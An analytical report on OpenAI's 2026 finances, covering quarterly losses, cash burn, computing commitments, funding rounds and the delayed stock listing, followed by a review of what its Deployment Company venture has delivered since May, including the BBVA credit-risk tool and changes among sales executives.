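OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third, according to documents seen by the Wall Street Journal and described by Dina. The adjusted operating margin improved from -150% to -109%, meaning OpenAI lost $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. Zitron's summary of The Information's first-quarter report gave a margin of -122%, which works out to a loss of about $7 billion.

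| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Adjusted margin | Implied costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | About $7.0 billion | -122% | About $12.7 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | -150% | $16.8 billion |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | -109% | $20.9 billion |

The last column adds the loss to revenue to give costs. Costs rose by about $4.1 billion in each of the second and third quarters, while revenue rose by $1 billion in the second and $3.3 billion in the third. The margin therefore improved because sales growth sped up, not because cost growth slowed.

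金融界 took the better margin as a sign that revenue was growing faster than the loss, while Landymore stressed that the extra revenue had not offset OpenAI's spending. Both are right about the third quarter, but they suggest very different outlooks for OpenAI.

Revenue grew by 49% and costs by 24%. If both rates continued, revenue would overtake costs in about a year. But costs grew by $0.8 billion more than revenue. If those dollar increases repeated every quarter, the loss would widen by $0.8 billion each time and OpenAI would never break even.

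OpenAI's own forecasts fall in between. The company expects revenue of nearly $13 billion in the fourth quarter and about $105 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). To reach $105 billion, revenue would have to grow by about 30% every quarter in 2027. Even then, if costs kept rising by $4.1 billion a quarter, OpenAI would have an adjusted loss of about $36 billion for the year, including $4 billion in the last quarter.

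With the $2.6 billion of share-based pay that the adjusted figure leaves out, OpenAI lost $1.35 for every dollar of third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the same quarter was 15%, and its operating loss was $567 million. Anthropic's method of counting partner sales affects its margin but not its loss in dollars, so it can't explain why OpenAI lost so much more.

### Cash burn

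OpenAI burned $8 billion in cash in 2025, and in February it expected to burn $25 billion in 2026. It is now on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

Most of the increase came after the spring. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, about half its adjusted operating loss. To reach $45 billion for the year, it would have to burn an average of nearly $14 billion a quarter for the rest of the year. Yang gives computing contracts and hardware as the main reasons. OpenAI is developing its own AI chip, called Jalapeño, and a consumer device, and it has to spend on both long before they can earn or save money.

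OpenAI had burned less than $4 billion in the latest quarter when it launched DeployCo in May, so it was under little immediate pressure for cash. Friar's reported worry about computing bills in later years looks more reasonable now than it did in April, because the forecast for this year's cash burn has risen by 80%.

OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. If it burns $20 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and receives $11 billion that investors have already agreed to provide, it would start 2027 with about $91 billion. Burning another $40 billion during 2027 would leave it with about $51 billion. On its own forecasts, OpenAI can therefore pay its bills through 2027 without raising more money.

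### The $278 billion projection

The Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI expected negative free cash flow of $278 billion between 2026 and the end of 2030. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and equipment, so negative free cash flow is roughly the same as cash burn. The $278 billion figure came from a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. Dey (2026) noted in *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

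OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. That means growth of about 77% a year. Revenue over the five years would total $840 billion, less than the roughly $856 billion OpenAI expected to spend on computing power and infrastructure alone.

If total revenue came in 10% lower and spending stayed the same, the gap would grow 30%, from $278 billion to $362 billion. OpenAI would need somewhat less computing power because it would serve fewer customers, but it would still have to pay for any capacity it had already reserved.

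Many reports treated the $278 billion gap as bad news, although OpenAI had projected a gap of about $305 billion in May. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, explains that the gap shrank despite a much higher computing bill because partners finance much of the construction. If OpenAI built a $10 billion data centre itself, its free cash flow would fall by $10 billion during construction. If a partner built it and charged OpenAI $2.5 billion a year for five years, OpenAI would pay more in total but much less at the start.

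A more optimistic sales forecast may also have helped. In April, The Next Web reported that OpenAI was aiming for revenue of $280 billion in 2030. By July the figure was $350 billion.

OpenAI now forecasts 2026 revenue of $35 billion, about 16% above its earlier forecast but slightly below the one in the July presentation. If the five-year cash burn total of $278 billion still holds, burning a combined $85 billion in 2026 and 2027 would leave $193 billion for the following three years. Average annual cash burn would then rise from $42.5 billion to about $64 billion.

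### What OpenAI has agreed to spend on computing

The total for OpenAI's computing plans has changed several times. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that its target was around $600 billion by 2030. The total for the same period in the July presentation was $856 billion.

The February figure was a smaller cut than it looked because it covered fewer years. Spread evenly, the original $1.4 trillion over eight years comes to $875 billion over five. By July, OpenAI was planning to spend almost that much by 2030, though Stan cautioned that the July total may include infrastructure that the February one left out. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts computing commitments through 2030 at $750 billion.

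The main contracts are with companies that rent out computing power. Most of the figures below come from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, and the CoreWeave figure comes from The Next Web.

| Supplier | Reported commitment | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | About five years from 2027 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Several years |
| Amazon Web Services | $138 billion | $100 billion of it over eight years |
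| CoreWeave | About $22 billion | Not reported |
| Cerebras | More than $10 billion | Through 2028 |

These add up to about $720 billion, but some of the payments will fall after 2030. OpenAI also has plans with Nvidia and Broadcom for at least 10 gigawatts of chips each. In 2025 it used about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in total.

Several of OpenAI's suppliers are also investors. Amazon planned to put $50 billion into the company, and Nvidia and Microsoft took part in the March funding round. Some of the money OpenAI raises therefore goes back to the companies that provided it. Their investments can get a project started but can't cover its full cost. For example, OpenAI has agreed to spend almost three times as much with Amazon as Amazon planned to invest.

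### How far OpenAI can delay its payments

The contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would owe if demand fell short. Some cloud contracts require customers to pay for reserved capacity even if they don't use it. Under others, charges start only when a data centre opens, so construction delays postpone the bills.

OpenAI may have some room to adjust. Munster, the analyst whose firm owns a stake in OpenAI, said in April that OpenAI could buy less computing power if its growth slowed. The plans with Nvidia and Broadcom are measured in gigawatts and would be easier to slow down than a contract for a fixed sum. OpenAI has also persuaded Microsoft to accept less money. An agreement completed in May caps OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft at a total of $38 billion through 2030, about $97 billion less than Sacra says OpenAI was previously on course to pay. The agreement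 did not reduce OpenAI's commitment to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

Suppliers also have reasons to be patient. Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data-centre business are counting on OpenAI for a considerable part of their future revenue, according to the Financial Times report summarised in 新浪网's *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (2026). If OpenAI could not pay its bills, Oracle might accept smaller payments over a longer period rather than leave a data centre empty. But Oracle has its own construction bills, which limits how long it could wait.

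The Oracle contract is probably the hardest commitment for OpenAI to cover with sales growth. It averages $60 billion a year and begins in 2027. OpenAI's forecasts for revenue and cash burn imply that it will spend about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. A full $60 billion payment to Oracle would take up almost all of that roughly $65 billion increase. The payments may well start lower, as Sacra suggests, but OpenAI would then owe more in 2028 and later, when it will probably have less cash.

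### The money raised in early 2026

Reports give two totals for OpenAI's last completed funding round, $110 billion and $122 billion, because they describe it at different stages. In February, OpenAI announced $110 billion of investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. When the round closed on 31 March, the total was $122 billion and the post-money valuation was $852 billion. The difference between those two figures is the same $730 billion, so more investors had joined on the original terms and added $12 billion.

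Amazon was to provide $15 billion of its $50 billion at first, and the rest only if certain conditions were met. OpenAI also had a credit line of about $4.7 billion, which would cover just over five weeks of this year's cash burn.

The Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI was on track to use up the March money by 2028. That fits the estimate above that about $51 billion would remain at the end of 2027.

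### The round at a $1.25 trillion valuation

In September, OpenAI sought $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. By late October, it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and was seeking up to $30 billion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round. People close to the talks described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing, Dina reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026).

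OpenAI has since cut the target to as much as $20 billion and given investors more time to commit, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). It has secured about $11 billion. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a higher figure from CNBC, which may have included money that investors had promised but not yet invested.

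One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. Investors also complained that OpenAI reveals too little about its finances and spends cash too quickly (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*). OpenAI responded by citing its third-quarter growth and said it now had nearly 100 million paying customers.

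The trouble may have as much to do with the price as with OpenAI's prospects. OpenAI asked for a $1.25 trillion valuation, 47% higher than March's, while shares in AI companies were falling. To raise $20 billion, it would have to sell about 1.6% of the company at that valuation or about 2.3% at March's, which it could easily give up. Investors who refuse to buy at $1.25 trillion might still buy at a lower valuation.

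### The listing put off to 2027

Altman wanted OpenAI to go public in the fourth quarter of 2026, while Friar reportedly preferred 2027. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, which kept the earlier date possible. On 20 August, Friar told employees that OpenAI was aiming to list by 2027 and called the listing "a milestone, another fundraise", according to Sacra. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, and OpenAI now plans to go public in the first half of 2027.

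Altman said OpenAI delayed its stock market listing because of concern about AI safety. Some investors told the Financial Times that another reason was doubt about whether the market would sensibly value a company with such large losses. Both may have contributed. The delay also gives OpenAI time to show more quarters of growth, but it will have to publish a larger annual loss when it lists.

Anthropic's listing in November showed that a large AI company could raise $81 billion by going public, according to Landymore, or more than $100 billion, according to Faisal. But Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion investors had first expected, and it was much closer to profit than OpenAI is. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless attitudes to AI improved.

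### The case that OpenAI can afford its spending

Even if OpenAI burned $45 billion a year, $100 billion in cash would last more than two years, and its revenue is growing fast. At the current pace of spending, it needs to add more than $4.1 billion of revenue a quarter to start reducing its adjusted loss. It added $3.3 billion in the third quarter, so it is close to that level.

New sales may also be more profitable than old ones. Sacra reports that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion in 2025 on inference, the computing used to answer customers' requests, and expected to spend $14.1 billion in 2026. Inference costs would still fall from about 64 cents to 40 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI plans to start using the Jalapeño chip widely in 2027, and early tests suggest it does considerably more work per unit of electricity than current chips.

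Much of the remaining spending is for growth OpenAI hopes to achieve later. If customers stopped arriving, it could train fewer models and sign fewer new contracts. Anthropic's results support this argument, since it sells similar products to similar customers and has come close to breaking even.

OpenAI would still have to raise money. If the July projection holds, it will start 2027 with about $91 billion and burn another $233 billion through 2030. It would need roughly $142 billion more, which it could raise at its current valuation by selling about a tenth of the company.

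### The case that it can't

OpenAI has a poor record of predicting its own spending. Its February forecast for this year's cash burn was $20 billion too low, and its plans for computing grew by more than 40% between February and July. Its projections for 2030 deserve little confidence if it can't forecast ten months ahead.

The revenue forecast is also very demanding, because OpenAI has to triple its sales in 2027 and more than triple them again by 2030, against a larger competitor and cheap Chinese models. AI prices have already fallen sharply. OpenAI charged $1 per million input tokens for its small GPT-5.6 Luna model and charges 10 cents for GPT-6 Luna, so it has to sell ten times as many input tokens to earn the same amount from them.

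Price cuts like that could also offset the improvement in inference costs. Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, so each dollar of sales leaves 33 cents to pay for research, new models, most staff and other expenses. If the margin stayed there, the projected $840 billion of revenue over five years would leave about $277 billion for those costs. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI's costs already exceed $80 billion a year.

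OpenAI could also face several problems at once. If sales were weak, it would need more money just as its share price fell and suppliers grew nervous about building for it. Some of those suppliers are investors in OpenAI and would be losing money on their own contracts with it at the same time.

### Where the two cases part

The cases differ most on how fast revenue will grow. If revenue grew 30% a quarter in 2027 and spending kept rising at its recent pace, OpenAI would come close to covering its operating costs by the end of that year. If revenue grew 15% a quarter, it would total about $75 billion in 2027. If spending stayed at the $145 billion that OpenAI's forecasts imply, the company would then burn about $70 billion instead of $40 billion and have only about $21 billion left at the end of the year.

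They also assume different profits on each sale. The optimistic case needs the cost of running models to fall faster than the prices OpenAI charges for them. The evidence is mixed, because OpenAI's models have become more efficient but it has also cut prices aggressively to win customers. A published gross margin for the second half of 2026 would be better evidence on this than another run rate.

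The terms of the computing contracts matter most if sales fall short. If OpenAI can spread its payments to Oracle over ten years instead of five, the average annual bill falls from $60 billion to $30 billion. Otherwise, it may need to cut research or sell shares on poor terms.

The optimistic case also depends on investors still valuing OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. At half its current valuation, OpenAI would have to sell about 18% of the company to raise $142 billion, instead of 10%. That would hurt existing shareholders but would be possible. The greater danger is that few investors would want to buy at any price after a bad year. It is too soon to assume that will happen. *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Financial Times also thought it too early to write OpenAI off as a future industry leader. OpenAI probably has until 2028 before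 it must either raise a very large sum or slow its spending. New business customers would help most if they were already paying substantial amounts by then.

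## What the Deployment Company has delivered since May 2026

OpenAI set up DeployCo to help win large business customers. In its first seven months, it has gained engineers quickly, mostly by buying other firms, but there is little public evidence of large contracts.

### How DeployCo got its engineers

The Tomoro purchase appears to have closed. Slaughter and May, the law firm that advised OpenAI on British competition and foreign investment rules, wrote that the deal "brought" about 150 engineers and deployment specialists into DeployCo. The closing date is unclear.

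On 8 July DeployCo agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, for an undisclosed price. Northslope builds AI systems for businesses, and its founders come from Palantir, whose use of embedded engineers DeployCo copied. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that the deal would bring DeployCo's total to "hundreds" of FDEs but still needed regulatory approval. By the end of July, 赵 described Northslope as already bought, though this may only have meant that the two sides had signed a deal, as with some early reports about Tomoro.

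OpenAI also planned to lend DeployCo some of its own engineers, according to the Wall Street Journal report that 赵 summarised. The in-house team had more than 100 people when Fournier, now at DeployCo, led it. Lending engineers makes DeployCo bigger but gives OpenAI no extra engineers overall.

Nobody has published an exact headcount. Colin Jarvis, who runs the in-house team, said that one to five engineers usually work with a customer for anywhere from a few months to several years. If DeployCo had 300 engineers, it could run 100 projects at once with teams of three, or 20 the size of the semiconductor project, which took about 15 engineers.

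### The search for customers

DeployCo was still choosing its first customers at the end of July. In August, TPG said DeployCo had started work at Conservice, which TPG owns a stake in. Conservice appears to be the only new client anyone has publicly named.

DeployCo also gained Tomoro's clients, such as Tesco. If they stayed, DeployCo had some revenue as soon as the deal closed. But Tomoro had won them before DeployCo existed, so those clients are poor evidence that DeployCo can win its own.

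The Deployment Company may have contracts with customers that haven't been publicly named. Companies often keep such projects quiet, and even OpenAI's best-documented example, the semiconductor company, is anonymous. A bank might not want its rivals to know which departments it is rebuilding around AI.

Still, Anthropic's venture, Ode, had more to show by late August, less than four months after Anthropic announced it. Parekh, summarising another Wall Street Journal article, named three clients. Two are accounting firms, Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly, where Ode's engineers were mapping how auditors work so that AI agents could take over some steps. The third is Chamberlain Group, which makes garage-door openers and belongs to Blackstone, one of Ode's main investors.

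At Chamberlain, teams of three engineers were helping to build a "digital doorman", a home camera service that recognises familiar faces and reports deliveries. Chamberlain expected the business to bring in $500 million a year by 2030, compared with the $160 million at most that it had forecast before the venture. The new forecast comes from a company whose owner would profit if Ode did well, but it is a dollar figure for work with a named client, and DeployCo has no public equivalent.

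### The BBVA credit-risk tool

The best-known result linked to DeployCo comes from the Spanish bank BBVA. Its risk team had spent several months building an AI tool to analyse the risk that borrowers won't repay. Then an OpenAI engineer showed the team a different way to build it, with some AI agents checking the work of others. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

The figures come from Fran Martínez López, BBVA's head of risk transformation, who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Martínez López was well placed to know how the tool performed, but BBVA is also an investor in DeployCo, so it gains if other companies hear that the engineers are worth hiring. Cleary Gottlieb, the bank's law firm on that deal, confirmed the investment. BBVA is also a big OpenAI customer. OpenAI says a multi-year agreement gives ChatGPT Enterprise to all 120,000 of the bank's employees, ten times as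 many as had it before.

The engineer came from OpenAI's in-house programme, and the tool was already working while DeployCo was still looking for its first customers. So DeployCo didn't do the work, though the case supports the idea behind the company.

Fournier gave The Decoder more detail about what seems to be the same project. BBVA had wanted to write its annual credit documents faster. OpenAI suggested assessing the risk continuously instead, so that the bank could see its exposure to each borrower every week or every day. If fighting broke out near an important shipping route, for example, BBVA could quickly check which loans were in danger. Continuous assessment could be worth much more than faster paperwork, and a good engineer might well see that opportunity when the bank's own staff had not.

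Fournier also said BBVA's system improved sharply between OpenAI's GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.5. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore have come from the newer model, which BBVA could have used without an engineer on site. To separate the two effects, BBVA would have to run the old design on the new model.

The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret, because the public accounts don't explain what counted as a correct answer. If 50 of 1,000 borrowers were heading for trouble, a tool that called every borrower safe would be 95% accurate but useless. A bank would much prefer a tool that caught 45 of the 50, even if it also wrongly flagged 195 safe borrowers and was only 80% accurate overall.

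BBVA's own analysts would make a better comparison than the earlier version of the tool, but their accuracy isn't public. The tool's effect on loan losses and on the time staff spend checking its answers isn't public either, and a fifth of those answers are still wrong. Using agents to check other agents also takes more computing, so each assessment probably costs BBVA more and earns OpenAI more.

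### OpenAI's other new sales routes

OpenAI was building several other ways to reach businesses in the same months, and some of them offer much the same help as DeployCo.

In February, three months before DeployCo launched, OpenAI promised that its engineers would work with the Frontier Alliances consultancies on customers' projects. Fortune (2026) reported that McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group would mainly advise on strategy, while Accenture and Capgemini would connect Frontier to customers' data and existing software.

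The $150 million partner network extended this approach to many more firms. When OpenAI introduced the network, it argued that no company can serve every customer in every market alone. By November the network had 2,500 partners, according to a headline on *Going 'All In' On OpenAI* (Haranas, 2026). The article profiles one partner, Eliza, a New York consulting firm that builds only on OpenAI's technology and has set up about 20,000 users of ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex. Its chief executive, Stephen Garden, said switching between AI models was still fairly easy, but he expected partners to settle on one supplier over time, as they had with cloud computing.

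IBM joined the network in August. It agreed to build Codex and ChatGPT into the platform its consultants use, to develop products with OpenAI for industries such as banking and telecoms, and to certify thousands of its consultants and engineers. Some of them will be forward deployed engineers trained through the network, according to *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026). An IBM client can therefore get an engineer trained on OpenAI's products without going to DeployCo.

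Mark Tauschek, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Greiner that such deals were becoming "table stakes", because every consultancy with the skills was picking an AI company to work with. He thought Microsoft had started with an advantage because it could quickly provide thousands of forward deployed engineers. If he is right, DeployCo's few hundred engineers may help OpenAI keep up with its rivals but not overtake them.

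OpenAI also hired people who had run similar programmes elsewhere. Philip Larson, who managed Google Cloud's partner network, now runs OpenAI's. Brian Kane, also from Google Cloud, leads the team that sells with Google, while Ignacio Guillen and Jason Adae came from partner sales at Amazon Web Services. *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud* (Haranas, 2026) describes their new roles. Guillen announced his move in October, too late to affect third-quarter sales.

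Cloud marketplaces, where Amazon, Google and Oracle sell other companies' software online, may matter more in the short run. OpenAI launched offers on all three in 2026. Colleen Kapase, who runs its partnerships, said OpenAI was attracted by the cloud companies' loyal customers, who have already committed large budgets to them (Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*). For example, a retailer that has promised to spend $10 million with Amazon may be able to use part of that money on OpenAI's models, which is easier than getting a new budget approved.

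OpenAI also now lets some major customers pay only when the AI completes a task, such as handling a customer's complaint, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. That could win over cautious buyers who would otherwise have wanted an engineer to show that the system works before they bought it.

These routes can overlap in a single sale. An insurer might hear about OpenAI from McKinsey, buy through Amazon's marketplace, hire Accenture to connect its databases and bring in two DeployCo engineers to build an agent for claims. All four companies could reasonably take credit for the contract.

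### Changes at the top

The executives responsible for selling to businesses changed almost completely between April and September.

| When (2026) | Change |
|---|---|
| April | Brad Lightcap moves from chief operating officer to special projects, including the private equity venture |
| June | Barret Zoph, head of enterprise sales, leaves after five months |
| Early July | Fidji Simo, head of applications, steps down for health reasons; Greg Brockman takes over the revenue organisation |
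| 11 August | Lightcap announces his departure |
| 13 August | OpenAI announces that Dali Rajic will replace Denise Dresser as chief revenue officer |
| Late August | The Information reports that Kaylin Voss, who ran sales in the Americas, is leaving after five months |
| September | Brian McCarthy joins from SpaceX to run worldwide sales |

Lightcap's departure affects DeployCo most directly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported in April, citing an internal memo, that overseeing the joint venture would be one of his main jobs. He announced his departure three months to the day after DeployCo launched. He said he wanted to "start something new" and had been thinking about problems outside OpenAI for some months (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). Nothing he said suggests that DeployCo was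 the reason.

Dresser had made the public case for the enterprise strategy in April and left after less than a year in the job. OpenAI (2026) credited Dresser with building the sales team and strengthening relationships with major customers. Rajic came from Wiz, a cybersecurity company that Google bought this year, and took over about 1,200 commercial staff. *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer?* (Forlini, 2026) reports that current and former employees said constant change had exhausted them.

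Former colleagues told Forlini that Rajic treats selling as a science. He scores each possible deal on factors such as who controls the budget and how the customer will decide, and he tracks early signs such as how many first meetings each salesperson arranges. This should make OpenAI's revenue easier to forecast before its stock market listing. The method may suit subscriptions better than DeployCo's projects, which can change direction after the engineers arrive, as BBVA's did. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales* that McCarthy was Rajic's first major hire.

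It is less clear who runs DeployCo. Fournier has been its chief technology officer since April and often speaks for it, but DeployCo does not appear to have publicly named a chief executive. OpenAI put Rajic in charge of its "global revenue organization" without mentioning DeployCo in the announcement, and it does not seem to have said who took over Lightcap's role. OpenAI has the final say as majority owner, but customers would want to know who is responsible before letting outside engineers into their most important systems.

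### Could DeployCo explain the third quarter?

OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled over the third quarter, according to Mills's sources. DeployCo was too small and too new to have caused much of that growth.

Second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $27 billion a year. If businesses supplied roughly half of it, doubling their spending would add about $13 billion a year. To produce that increase with 300 engineers, DeployCo would have had to bring in more than $40 million a year per engineer. If it charged customers $500,000 a year per engineer, which is only a guess, fees would total $150 million, or about 1% of the increase.

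Customers' spending on OpenAI's models could eventually be worth much more than the fees, but it takes time to build up. Even at the semiconductor project's fastest pace of three months, a customer that DeployCo chose at the end of July would not have put its first uses of AI into production until the end of October, a month after the quarter ended.

DeployCo might have helped sales before its engineers started work, since its investors could have encouraged the businesses they sponsor to buy ChatGPT seats or use the API. But even if all 2,000 of those businesses had begun spending $1 million a year, which is very unlikely, that would account for only about 15% of the increase. Better models, new products and lower prices are a more plausible explanation for the quarter's increase.

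DeployCo projects that began in August or September could still start to affect OpenAI's revenue in the first half of 2027, around the time OpenAI plans to list its shares.

### What OpenAI would need to disclose

A few figures would show whether DeployCo is working, if OpenAI explained how it had calculated them.

- Revenue, with the contracts that came with Tomoro and Northslope shown separately from new ones. Sales to the investors' own companies should be separate too, because those companies may have had a push from their owners. Even a rough count of contracts worth more than $10 million would help.
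- Profit margins, including what DeployCo pays for the engineers it borrows. If OpenAI lends them for less than they cost, DeployCo will look more profitable than it is. The guaranteed return also sets a high bar. At $700 million a year, it comes to more than $2 million for each of 300 engineers, although the investors could also earn it through a rise in DeployCo's value.
- Renewals, meaning how many customers pay for a second project or keep using the first one after the engineers leave. Customers who no longer need engineers may not renew with DeployCo, even if the work went well, so OpenAI should report the two separately.
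- Spending on OpenAI's models at DeployCo's clients, compared with similar customers who had no engineers.

The last comparison matters most because DeployCo planned to start with companies that had worked with OpenAI for years and would probably have spent more anyway. Suppose a client's spending on models rose from $2 million to $5 million a year after a project. If spending by similar customers without DeployCo's engineers rose from $2 million to $4 million over the same period, DeployCo could take credit for about $1 million of the $3 million increase.
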